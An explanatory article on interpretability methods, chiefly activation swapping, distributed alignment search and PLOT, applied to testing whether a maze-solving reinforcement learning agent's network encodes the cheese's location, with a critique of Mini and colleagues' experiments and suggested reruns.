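- A displacement site carries "0 columns across, 2 rows up". Counted from (3, 3), that is (3, 5). The wall at (3, 4) blocks the direct way. Going round on the left takes four steps, and going round on the right takes six because of the wall at (4, 4), so the agent goes **left**.
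- An action site carries "up". The agent tries to go **up**, straight into the wall.
- If later layers make no use of the site, nothing changes and the agent goes **down**.

In the matching goal-only pair, the source has the same walls as the base and the agent at (3, 3), and only the goal moves, to (5, 3). The source action is right. An absolute-goal site sends the agent towards (5, 3), which is to the right. A displacement site carries "2 columns right", which leads from (3, 3) to the same square, and an action site carries "right". Because all three produce the same action, this pair can be used to distinguish an inert site from the others but not to separate the other three.

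A same-goal control uses a source episode in which the goal is in the same place as in the base episode, but the agent or the walls have moved. For example, suppose the source is an open grid with the agent at (1, 1) and the goal at (3, 1), its location in the base, so the source action is right. A site that carries only the goal's location should leave the base action, down, unchanged. A site that carries the goal's displacement from the agent, 2 columns right, would change the action to right, as would a site that carries the source action. The control detects both, but a site with no effect on the action also passes. The table summarizes the three tests.

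| What the site carries | Mixed pair | Goal-only pair | Same-goal control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute goal location | right | right | down |
| Displacement from the agent | left | right | right |
| Chosen action, or the complete layer | up | right | right |
| Nothing that later layers use | down | down | down |

One mixed pair is not enough to identify a site. A site that carried the displacement together with the source's empty grid would also produce "up", because without walls the way to (3, 5) is straight ahead. A site that carried the source agent's position along with the goal would produce "up" too. "Right" could also be an accident, if the swap disrupted the network and "right" was its usual output when disrupted. Researchers therefore need many mixed pairs, in which the predicted action varies and the rival explanations' predictions differ from it in different ways.

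They should also avoid ties. From (3, 3), a shortest route to a goal at (5, 1) can start by going either right or down. In such cases f should return both actions, and a pair is useful only if the rival explanations have no allowed actions in common.

Work on language models uses the same design. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside networks, tests whether a site carries the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question or the letter that labels it. Both the position and the letters differ between the two questions in each pair. Suppose that brown is the right answer, listed fourth with the letter D in the base and second with the letter R in the source. After the swap, the model should answer B, the label of the second option in the base, if the site carries the position, and R if it carries the letter. Copying the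 complete activations at a word located the variable well in some layers but did poorly on average, because it moved position and letter together.

### Pairs that cannot fail

The choice of pairs also affects what an IIA score means. The high-level model often predicts that a swap will change nothing, for example when both cheese squares lie in the same direction, and a site that has no effect on the network's behavior passes every such test.

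Suppose that we test 200 pairs, and that in 120 of them the model predicts the base action. The swap leaves the action alone in all 120. In the other 80, where the action should change, it changes as predicted in 40. Then

IIA = (120 + 40) / 200 = 80%

But on the 80 pairs where the action should change, the swap works only 40 times, or 50%. A site with no effect on the action would score 0% on those pairs and 60% overall. The tiny two-input network's overall score is inflated in the same way. Only 4 of its 16 pairs should change the answer, and 3 of those succeed, so its score drops from 94% on all pairs to 75% on those 4. A site with no effect would score 75% on all 16.

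The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues calls a pair impactful if the high-level model predicts a different output with the swap than without it. For the mouse, a pair is informative in this sense if

f(G_s, P_b, M_b) ≠ f(G_b, P_b, M_b)

Pairs drawn at random from mazes are often uninformative. At a dead end, the mouse has only one way to go, wherever the cheese is. Even at a square with two exits, one may lead to most of the maze. If 90 of the possible cheese squares lie beyond one exit and 10 beyond the other, two squares drawn at random lie beyond different exits only 18% of the time, so an inert site would score 82%. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out the crucial cases altogether.

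Uninformative pairs are still useful, because a swap that changes the action in one of them has changed something it shouldn't. The same-goal control deliberately tests for this. It is better to report the scores for informative and uninformative pairs separately, because they measure different things and averaging them can let a good result on one hide a bad result on the other.

### Choosing episodes before the swap

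A swap is hard to interpret if the high-level model mispredicts one of the unpatched episodes. If f predicts "left" for the base and the network moves down, a mismatch after the swap may only repeat that error. The 2021 study therefore kept only examples that the network answered correctly, and Mueller and colleagues drop any example in which the model gets the base or a source wrong. If the mouse has a goal its designers did not intend, the filter should keep the episodes that the fitted model predicts correctly, whether or not the mouse reaches the cheese.

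With a mixed pair, one can apply the same filter to the moved-goal run. In the pairs that remain, the high-level model predicts the same action that the network takes in that run, so the patched action can be compared with either.

The filter limits the conclusion to the pairs that pass it. If f predicts 90% of episodes and its errors are independent, both episodes pass in 81% of pairs, and all three pass in 73%. An IIA of 100% on those pairs would not show how the network handles the rest, where it may use another mechanism. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, correctly answered 79% of one set of school science questions in the MIB benchmark, so at least 21% of the questions drop out. The researcher should also decide on the filter before running any swaps, because removing pairs after seeing them fail would guarantee a good score.

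Each remaining pair can be used twice, the second time with the base and source exchanged. If every base has the cheese on the left and every source has it on the right, a swap that only disrupts the network could still score 100%, provided a disrupted mouse always goes right. Testing both orders lowers that score to 50%, because the mouse should go left in the exchanged pairs and doesn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz build their test sets this way, pairing each example with its mirror image. Grant, who copies activations between different networks, reports the accuracy for the worst direction. That is safer than an average if the claim is that the copied information means the same thing in both networks.

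### One action or a whole trajectory

All these scores are based on a single action, which is the cleanest test for the maze network. The network receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so a swap at one step affects only one move. At the next step, the network computes the cheese's location again from the real image. The mouse may then turn back, but that would not be evidence against the site.

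To redirect the mouse for a whole episode, researchers have to repeat the swap at every step and decide what to copy each time. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes one method, used on robot policies. The researchers recorded a successful episode and, at each step of another episode, overwrote the activations with those from the same step of the recording. If the new episode outlasted the recording, the policy continued without the swap. Applied to the mouse, this method would copy activations from an episode in which the mouse is also moving. An action site would replay the source mouse's moves in order, and a displacement site would give the distance from the source mouse's position at that step. An absolute-goal site would give the same location throughout, and the mouse would find its own way there through the base maze.

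Another option is to build a new source at each step, with the mouse at its current position in the base and the cheese on the chosen square, so that each step uses a goal-only pair. This may steer the mouse more reliably, but it has the same weakness as other goal-only pairs, which is that copying the complete layer would steer the mouse just as well.

The score also depends on how much of the trajectory must be correct. In one of Grant's tasks, a network sees some objects and must then produce the same number of responses and stop. A swap of the count succeeds only if every predictable output in the trial is correct. In a comparison of language models, Grant scored single outputs instead. Scoring whole trials can give a much lower result. If each step were independently correct with probability 0.95, a run of 20 steps would be entirely correct only 36% of the time.

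One could instead score only whether the mouse reaches the source episode's square. This is more forgiving, since the mouse can recover from a wrong turn, but it can also count as a success a mouse that passes the square on its way to the corner. Scoring only the first move at a junction avoids both problems, and junctions are also where the high-level model's prediction is most likely to differ from the base action.

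## How is the part of the network that carries the goal found?

Researchers have to propose which part of the network carries the goal before they can test it with a swap. The maze network has 32,768 activations at its halfway point, and any subset of them, or any set of weighted combinations of them, could carry the goal. Researchers find candidates by looking at activations, by swapping large blocks one at a time, or by training a search method on the results of many swaps.

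### Choosing by eye and by layer

Each of the 128 channels at that layer is a 16 × 16 grid, so one can plot it as a picture. Mini and colleagues compared these pictures for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and identified eleven channels in which a patch of high activation moved with the cheese. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports similarly readable channels in a network that plays Sokoban, where single channels represent the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a particular direction.

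A researcher who chooses channels by eye doesn't use the results of any swap, so a successful swap afterwards is fresh evidence. But people only recognise codes that look like maps. If the cheese's location showed up only in the difference between two channels, a researcher looking at each channel separately would miss it. Mini and colleagues concluded from their steering experiments that the network had further cheese-seeking circuits outside their eleven channels.

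Trying every combination of channels is impractical, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose eleven from 128. Even for a layer of 32 activations, Geiger and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing every set of 16 would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years, so they limited their brute-force search to blocks of neighbouring activations.

Whole-state patching also requires no training. The researcher replaces every activation at one location in the network, records the effect, and moves on to the next location. In a language model, a location is usually one word at one layer, and the results form a map of where a swap changes the answer. In the maze network, a map of complete layers would be of little use, because copying a complete layer generally just produces the action from the source episode.

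Patching one location at a time can miss a goal that the network stores in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this redundancy as a general problem for causal methods.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in that 2023 paper, learns which mixtures of activations to swap. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation, and the layer's value along that direction is the weighted sum of its activations. DAS learns k directions for a layer with d activations and stores them as the columns of a matrix W. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to each other. If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations in the base and source episodes, the swap replaces h_b with

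h_b + WWᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here Wᵀ(h_s − h_b) gives the difference between the source and base activations along each of the k chosen directions, and multiplying by W converts those k differences into changes to the d activations. The part of the activations at right angles to the chosen directions keeps its base value.

The tiny two-input network, where swapping h₁ alone failed for one pair, shows why this helps. The value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals the first input x₁, apart from rounding. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping along this direction gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum of 1.88 exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", which is correct for a first input of 1 from the source and a second input of 1 from the base. Copying both activations would have given a sum of 1.28 and the output "false".

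For the mouse, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a number of directions k, and start with random orthonormal directions W.
2. Make the swap above for one pair of episodes, and run the rest of the network.
3. Compare the resulting action probabilities with the predicted action, a* = f(G_s, P_b, M_b).
4. Adjust W slightly to make a* more probable, keeping its columns orthonormal. The network's own weights never change.
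5. Repeat with other pairs until the score stops improving, then measure IIA on new pairs.

The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the cross-entropy

L(W) = −(1/n) Σ log π(a*)

where π(a*) is the probability of the predicted action after the swap and the sum runs over n pairs. A pair contributes 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, but only 0.11 if it is 0.9. IIA can't serve as the loss because a tiny change to W usually leaves the most probable action the same, so the score gives no hint about which way to adjust W.

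Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The high-level model has one variable for each pair's equality. DAS found sites for both variables with an IIA of 100%, while the best block of neighbouring activations reached 60%. Replacing the learned directions with the closest individual activations gave 73%. All these figures come from the pairs used in training, and the DAS figures are the best of three runs with different random starts. They show that suitable directions exist for those pairs, but a fair estimate of the accuracy would need other pairs.

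### How many directions?

In ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses the layer and the number of directions for each variable, k, by hand. For a version of that network with 16 activations per layer, the IIA at the first layer was 88% with one direction for each variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. At the third layer it stayed at about 50% for all three values of k, so changing k would not have made up for searching the wrong layer.

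A larger k is not always better, because when k equals d, WWᵀ is the identity matrix and the swap copies the whole layer. It is sensible to increase k until the score on separate pairs stops improving, then keep the smallest k that scores close to the best. A goal location might need only two directions if the network stores its column along one and its row along the other, but many more if the network has a separate direction for each part of the maze.

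Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this choice with a method called boundless DAS. It learns a full rotation of the layer, which gives d new coordinates, along with a boundary that determines how many of them to swap. Coordinate i after the swap is

(1 − mᵢ) × base value + mᵢ × source value

With a single variable, the weight mᵢ is close to 1 for coordinates before the boundary and close to 0 after it. The change is gradual at first so that training can move the boundary in small steps. For example, with the boundary at 10, coordinate 8 might start with a weight of 0.88 and coordinate 12 with 0.12. Training gradually sharpens the transition, and for the final test every weight is exactly 0 or 1.

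Trying every k for a layer with 1,024 activations would take up to 1,024 runs of ordinary DAS, while boundless DAS takes one. However, its rotation matrix is large, with 16.8 million entries for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per word at each layer. Wu and colleagues still had to choose where to look, and they searched 7 of the 32 layers with three random starts each.

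Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two limits, and it was right 85% of the time. A high-level model with one variable for "above the lower limit" reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% at its best location, and a model with a variable for each limit reached 86%. Two rival models, one using the midpoint of the range and the other treating the range as a single unit, peaked at 70% and 72%. Random rotations already gave these rivals about 60%, so the search improved their scores by only about 10 to 12 points. In the successful searches, each variable needed only 5–10% of the available dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

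Once DAS has found a site, a second search inside it can show what the site stores. Geiger and colleagues found directions in a language network that seemed to represent whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "mammal". But half of those directions could be used to swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97–98%, so the site was actually storing the two words separately. The equality site in the smaller network did not split this way. A site that seems to carry the cheese's displacement from the mouse needs the same check, because it might store the two positions separately.

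### Which answer should training aim for?

DAS needs the correct answer for every training swap, and researchers normally get it from the high-level model. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) train the same kind of directions, but their target is the probabilities that the unmodified network gives to the possible answers.

The choice of training target mattered when the network was wrong. On 111 pairs of science questions for which Gemma 2 2B answered the source question incorrectly, swapping directions trained on the model's own probabilities reproduced its answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the officially correct answers. The equivalent for the mouse would be to train W on the action probabilities from the moved-goal run. If the mouse ignores distant cheese, W would then learn to reproduce that behavior. Training on a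 simple f would instead push W toward directions that make the mouse seek cheese it normally ignores.

Muratore and Mathis also found that, on a multiple-choice task, reshuffling which source was paired with which base lowered IIA by at most 1.3 points, while drawing the sources from a less varied pool lowered it by 5.6 points. This suggests that training on many different source episodes would help in the maze. Random pairing may work less well there, because many random pairs of mazes are uninformative.

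### Matching sites by their effects

DAS has to run separately at each candidate layer. PLOT, a method from Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, narrows down the candidates first, without training any directions. Applied to the mouse, it would work like this:

1. Swap each candidate site, such as a layer or a channel, in many pairs of episodes, and record how the action probabilities change. The list of changes is the site's signature.
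2. Make the same swaps in the high-level model, and record how its action changes when G′ takes the source's value. This gives the goal variable's signature.
3. Match variables to sites by optimal transport. Each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute among the sites, and sending weight to a site costs more the more their signatures differ. The method finds a cheap overall distribution, with a small penalty for concentrating the weight too sharply.
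4. On new pairs, choose how many of the highest-weighted sites to swap together and how strongly.
5. Measure IIA on a third set of pairs.

PLOT can first choose a layer, then repeat the matching to choose groups of activations inside it. One variant can give irrelevant sites zero weight, which helps when most candidate sites are unrelated to the variable.

PLOT needs mixed pairs as much as the final test does, because on goal-only pairs an action site would have the same signature as the goal variable. The strength setting also needs checking. The weights sum to 1, so swapping four equally weighted sites at strength 4 copies the source values exactly, and a higher strength pushes the activations past those values.

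On the task of comparing pairs of objects, PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3% in 4 seconds, and DAS reached 99.7% in 184 seconds, including its search over layers and numbers of directions. The harder test used multiple-choice questions and Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The table shows four of the methods that Chang and colleagues compared. Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and the masking method learns which of them to swap.

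| Method | IIA, answer's position | IIA, answer's letter | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 25 |
| PLOT alone, principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 68 |
| Masking, principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 15 |

Of the two variables, position is more like a goal location, because it is an intermediate variable that the model uses to work out the letter it outputs. On position, PLOT alone scores almost 16 points below DAS, compared with 3.5 points below when averaged over both variables. Simple masking does as well as PLOT alone on position in less than a quarter of the time. PLOT looks most useful for deciding where to run DAS, since that combination lost 4 points on position and took a twentieth of the time.

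### Sharing directions across the maze

None of these methods uses the grid in a convolutional network. Applying DAS to the maze network's middle layer in the ordinary way would require 32,768 weights for each direction and more than a billion entries for a full rotation. But the eleven channels suggest a much simpler code, in which the cheese's location corresponds to where on the grid a channel is active.

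Because the filters are the same at every cell, a mixture of channels that marks the cheese at one cell should also mark it at the others, except perhaps near the edges, where the filters run off the image. We can therefore learn k directions over the 128 channels, store them in a matrix V, and use them at all 256 cells:

h_b(i, j) + VVᵀ(h_s(i, j) − h_b(i, j)) for every cell (i, j)

Each direction now has 128 weights. The swap has to cover the whole grid because it must erase the mark at the cheese's location in the base episode and add one at its location in the source episode. The swap still replaces a lot of information, since one shared direction carries 256 values, one for each cell.

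Swapping hand-picked channels is the special case of distributed alignment search (DAS) in which each swapped direction has all its weight on one channel. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes more generally that swaps of individual neurons often amount to DAS with no rotation.

This version of DAS follows from the architecture rather than from established practice, but researchers have shared directions across a grid in related ways. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trains probes that treat each square of the board as a separate example. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the 32 channels at a single square, using the same weights for every square. Giving the probes a 3 × 3 patch of squares instead hardly improved them. They added the probes' directions to the activations at chosen squares to make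 the agent take a longer route. In the last of the network's three main layers, this worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for directions from untrained probes. Bush and colleagues got their directions by predicting the agent's future moves, and they added these directions instead of swapping activations, but the result shows that one set of channel weights can have the intended effect at many places on a board.

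Sharing one mixture across the whole maze would miss a code that uses different mixtures in different parts of it. Sharing is also impossible in layers without a grid, such as a fully connected layer near the output, so ordinary DAS has to be used there.

### Holding out goal locations and mazes

A search can succeed in training by finding directions that happen to work for the cheese squares used there. This can easily occur with 32,768 activations and perhaps a hundred squares. To show that a site carries location in general, researchers need to swap in locations that were not used in the search.

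The episodes should fall into three groups: one for learning W or V, one for choosing the layer, k and the best random start, and one for a single final test. The final group should contain new mazes and new cheese squares, with scores ideally reported separately for new squares in familiar mazes, familiar squares in new mazes, and new squares in new mazes. If scores drop only for new squares, the search has probably learned a list of locations, while a drop only in new mazes may mean that the site also carries information about the walls.

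Holding out whole regions of the maze is a better test than holding out single squares. The game's grid is 25 × 25 and the layer's is 16 × 16, so each of the layer's cells covers about one and a half squares in each direction. A held-out square may therefore share a cell with one used in training, which makes the test too easy. But if a region never contained cheese in training, ordinary DAS has almost no information about which weights to use there, and the swap could fail even though the network encodes locations in that region well. Shared directions avoid this problem because the V learned from cheese on the left of the maze also applies on the right.

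The held-out region must also be one where the mouse heads for the cheese in the moved-goal run. Otherwise, a failed swap would not be evidence about whether the site carries the goal.

In the closest published test, Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on Alpaca using one price range, $5.49 to $8.49, and tested it on another, $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. They also ran the search on a copy of the network with random weights, which had no mechanism to find. Some sites still reached 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but the score fell to 0% in all their tests with changed inputs and instructions. As a similar safeguard, one task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public training data.

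### Counting the attempts

Suppose a researcher runs 360 searches, one for each combination of 15 layers, 8 values of k and 3 random starts. Suppose no site carries the goal, and each swap sends the mouse down the predicted one of two corridors half the time by chance. On 100 pairs, a single site would score about 50%, but the best of 360 independent attempts would score about 65% on average. If a report gave only the best score, readers could wrongly conclude that the site carries the goal.

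A common standard is to accept a result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time. For one attempt, that means at least 59 successes in 100. For the best of 360 attempts, dividing the 5% by 360 raises the threshold to 69. This correction is stricter than necessary because the attempts would overlap in practice, sharing episodes and layers. However, each search tests many directions before choosing a final W, which inflates scores on the training pairs even within a single run.

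Testing the best-scoring site on new pairs solves most of the problem, because a site that scored well only by chance will drop to about 50%. This only works if the researcher doesn't return to the search after seeing the result. Adding test pairs until the score looks good causes a similar bias. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies "anytime-valid" statistics to such tests, whose guarantees hold even if the researcher keeps checking the results and decides when to stop.

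*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent responses to pictures of people, without correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network. Repeating the entire search on that network and comparing the best scores from the two networks would account for the number of attempts. A mouse with random weights can't find its way through a maze, so a mouse that always seeks the corner may be a better control. If 360 searches are enough to find a swap that makes the corner-seeking mouse head for the source episode's cheese location in 65% of pairs, then the same score in a cheese-seeking mouse is weak evidence of a goal variable.

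## What did swapping activations show in a maze-solving network?

Mini and colleagues ran the earliest experiments that come close to this test, on the network trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 region. They swapped activations between mazes and edited activations by hand. Their results are fairly good evidence that part of the network carries the cheese's location and that the mouse's choice at a fork depends on it. But they counted how often the action changed, not how often it changed to the predicted action, so their results don't give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

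### How the eleven channels came to light

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Mini and colleagues describe how they found the channels. They had already computed how much the cheese's presence changed each activation in the middle layer. Peli then looked through the affected channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese and had no other visible effect. The team then found ten more channels by moving the cheese and watching how the other channels changed.

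This way of choosing depends on looking at the right layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) plotted channels in one of the maze networks from Langosco and colleagues. In an early-middle layer, they found channels that picked out the area around the mouse but none that picked out the cheese. They suggest that the cheese may become identifiable only in deeper layers.

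### Swaps at the decision square

For each of 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze with different walls and copied the eleven channels from that run into the run on the original maze. The cheese in the second maze was on a different square from the original in mixed pairs, and on the same square in same-goal controls. The researchers then checked the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner separate.

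The most probable action there changed in 40% of cases (80 mazes) when the cheese squares differed and in 11% (22 mazes) when they matched, a gap far too large to be luck. The 11% figure also counts against the idea that the channels simply hold the chosen action. With different walls, the source mouse would often be about to move in a different direction, so copying its decision should have changed the base action much more often. But the 11% does suggest, as the researchers say, that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location.

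The paper's pictures show where the mouse went after a swap. If the source's cheese was near the top right corner, the mouse went to the square where that cheese had been. If it was in the bottom right corner, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. The fitted model with a selector allows for this, because the mouse often ignores real cheese that far from the top right corner.

But the swap could have only hidden the real cheese. A mouse that no longer notices any cheese goes towards the top right by default, which is roughly where it went in both sets of pictures. Hiding the cheese would also change the action at many decision squares, since the unmodified mouse often turns towards the cheese there. So the 40% could come from hiding the real cheese at least as much as from making the mouse act as if the cheese were somewhere else. Swapping in the same channels from a maze with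 no cheese would show how much of the 40% comes from hiding alone.

### Averaging over every square

A second resampling test produced weaker results. The researchers measured how much a swap changed the action probabilities at every open square in 30 mazes, then averaged the changes. They used total variation distance, which is 0% if the probabilities stay the same and 100% if all the probability moves from one action to another. They ran the same test on eleven other channels chosen at random. The post also gives figures for two single channels, channel 55 and the randomly chosen channel 52.

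| Channels swapped | Cheese on the same square | Cheese on a random square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location matters for the cheese channels and not for the others, as expected. But if the eleven cheese channels held only the cheese's location, swapping their activations between mazes with the cheese on the same square should have almost no effect. Instead, about 70% of the effect remains, at 0.88%. Alex, one of the researchers, thought the numbers were a bit weaker than expected under the hypothesis. The researchers' partial explanation is that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the action, so any disturbance to them has a larger effect.

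The average is also a poor summary because most open squares are in corridors where the mouse should keep going regardless of where the cheese is. An average of 1.26% could come from tiny changes everywhere, or from a complete reversal at one square in 80 and no change at the rest. Only the reversal would much affect the mouse's route. A commenter on the post suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it.

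The choice of source mazes may have weakened the effect further. The post describes copying all eleven channels from a single alternative maze, but the paper's appendix describes generating new mazes for each channel. If the appendix is meant literally, the eleven channels in the random condition could have encoded up to eleven different cheese squares, giving the later layers contradictory information. Copying all the channels from one maze might then have had a larger effect than 1.26%.

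In the post's procedure, a single run on the alternative maze supplied the activations for every position of the mouse in the original maze. If the channels held the displacement from mouse to cheese, the copied value would have been wrong for nearly all of those positions, even with the cheese on the same square in both mazes. In the post's example maze, swaps with the cheese on the same square changed the action probabilities by only 0.2% on average, compared with 1.3% when the cheese squares differed. This suggests that the channels held the cheese's absolute location, at least in that maze.

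### Why 40% is not an interchange intervention accuracy

A swap can change the mouse's action to the wrong one, and in some mazes the action should stay the same. The paper does not report in how many of the 200 mazes the mouse would have acted differently if the cheese had really been on the source's square, so we don't know how high the 40% would have been if the swap had worked perfectly.

The swap changed the action in 80 of the 200 mazes. Suppose that moving the real cheese would change it in 90. The published figure of 80 is then consistent with an IIA as high as 95% or as low as 15%. In the best case, all 80 changes are among those 90 mazes and each new action is correct. The 110 mazes where the action should stay the same are also correct, which makes 190 of 200. In the worst case, all 80 changes are among those 110 mazes, so they are wrong, and so are the 90 mazes where the action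 should have changed but didn't. That leaves only 30 correct.

The 11% figure is easier to convert into a rate of agreement with the high-level model. When the cheese is on the same square in both mazes, that model predicts no change in the action. The result of the swap therefore matched the prediction 89% of the time, assuming the model predicts the original actions correctly. But a site with no influence on the action would have scored 100% on those pairs.

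A rerun that yields a proper score would need only a few extra steps:

1. Draw pairs of mazes of the same size. Place the cheese on squares whose row and column numbers, counted from zero, are both even. The maze generator always leaves these squares open, so the source's cheese square cannot be inside a wall of the base maze.
2. Put the mouse on the base maze's decision square and record its action. Then move the cheese to the source's square and record the action again. The share of pairs in which the two actions differ is the missing ceiling.
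3. Put the cheese back, copy the eleven channels from the source, and record the action a third time.
4. Compare this action with the one from the moved-cheese run and with the fitted model's prediction. Report the accuracy separately for pairs where the action should change and pairs where it should not.
5. Repeat the swap with eleven random channels and with a source that contains no cheese.

Mini and colleagues published their code and data, and the network is small, so this experiment would be easy to run. It would also test whether patching the channels relocates the cheese for the network or only hides it. If it only hides the cheese, the patched mouse should fail to reach the cheese location from the source episode whenever that location lies down a branch that leads neither to the real cheese nor to the corner.

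### Steering the mouse by hand

Edits that use no source episode give better evidence that the channels can relocate the goal. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid cell corresponding to a chosen square, and let the later layers compute as usual. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed only one of 32,768 activations, although the team had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze.

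To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each target with the per-step path probability from their behavioural tests. On 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target produced a higher average than either edit.

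At these average probabilities, a mouse would rarely complete a long path without a mistake. For a ten-step path, it would do so 1.3% of the time if it took each correct step with probability 0.647, and 2.6% of the time with probability 0.695. The averages also combine squares where steering works well with squares where it mostly fails. Scores were lower for targets further from the path to the top right corner, although the edit raised the score at every distance. For the largest mazes, one of the team guessed in the comments, without having run the statistics, that steering would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right.

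Because the edits had a weaker effect than moving the real cheese, the researchers infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. This is plausible, but a single high value only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces in a channel, and later layers may respond to it less strongly for that reason alone. A goal-only swap would remove this doubt by giving the eleven channels their natural activations from a run with the cheese on the target square. If the swap also had a weaker effect than moving the cheese, the rest of the effect would have to come from other channels.

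### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer. They ran the network at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step of the episode. Across 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

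At the starting square, subtracting the difference from the activations with cheese leaves exactly the activations without cheese, so the edit just copies the whole layer from a cheese-free run. The test is informative once the mouse has moved, because the vector still comes from the starting square. The edit also works there, which suggests that the cheese's contribution to the layer depends little on where the mouse is. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour partly incoherent, so the edit's effect is not just due to damaged activations.

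The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. We would expect this if subtracting the vector removes the signal for cheese at one location before it reaches the later layers. In some mazes the edited mouse behaved exactly as it would without cheese, but not in others. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it did almost nothing, perhaps because the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal has no further effect.

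The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing the original maze with a version whose open space extended further up at the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects. The two edits therefore apparently don't interfere with each other, though neither vector has opposite effects when added and subtracted.

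### A belief about the cheese or a motive to seek it

In the post, Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why it wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change what the agent believes about the maze, not what it wants.

The team's main conclusion was that the network has several channels for the cheese's location, which a single all-purpose belief would not need, and seems to use them differently. Each appears to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Raising an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as raising one in channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to the output, also suggested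 that later layers use channels 55 and 42 in different ways.

In a further reply, the author explained that "motivation" meant whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. The author argued that motivation has to be made of simple parts at some level, and that one of them will be a record of where the cheese is. The commenter agreed that motives reduce to simple parts, but objected that editing beliefs would be an unreliable way to control a more capable agent with complicated plans. Making such an agent behave in a particular way, the commenter said, would require finding its values, if it stores them separately. The author accepted this and said that the project was mainly about understanding how learned motives are structured.

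Under the high-level model, the commenter's description of what the swaps tested is the better one. The swaps changed G′, the internal copy of the cheese's location, which is closer to a belief than a motive. The selector S, which determines whether the mouse goes for the cheese or the corner, is closer to a motive, and nobody swapped it separately. The differences between channels could also arise if the network had several partial records of the location, each reliable in different places.

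The maze is poorly suited to testing whether the activations carry only the cheese's location or also the attraction to it, because the network uses the location only to go there. Suppose an agent had learned to approach the cheese in mazes with a white background and avoid it in mazes with a black one. We could then copy the activations from a white maze into a black maze where the cheese is in a different square. If the mouse avoided the copied location, the activations would carry a location that the network can use for either purpose. If the mouse approached it, they would carry the attraction as well.

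### From a location to a direction

The encoding looks quite different near the output of the same network. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer has a high total activation when the mouse should go up. In one pair of mazes that differed by a single wall, the total was 36.7 when the path to the cheese led up and 1.9 when it led right. Channel 73 has a high total activation when the mouse should go right.

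When the cheese was in the training region and the total in channel 121 was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up, and at decision squares the mouse nearly always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was above 30, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but the path up usually led to the corner and not to the cheese. So the channel seems to represent something closer to "go up", whichever target makes that the right move, and it does not represent the cheese's direction in general.

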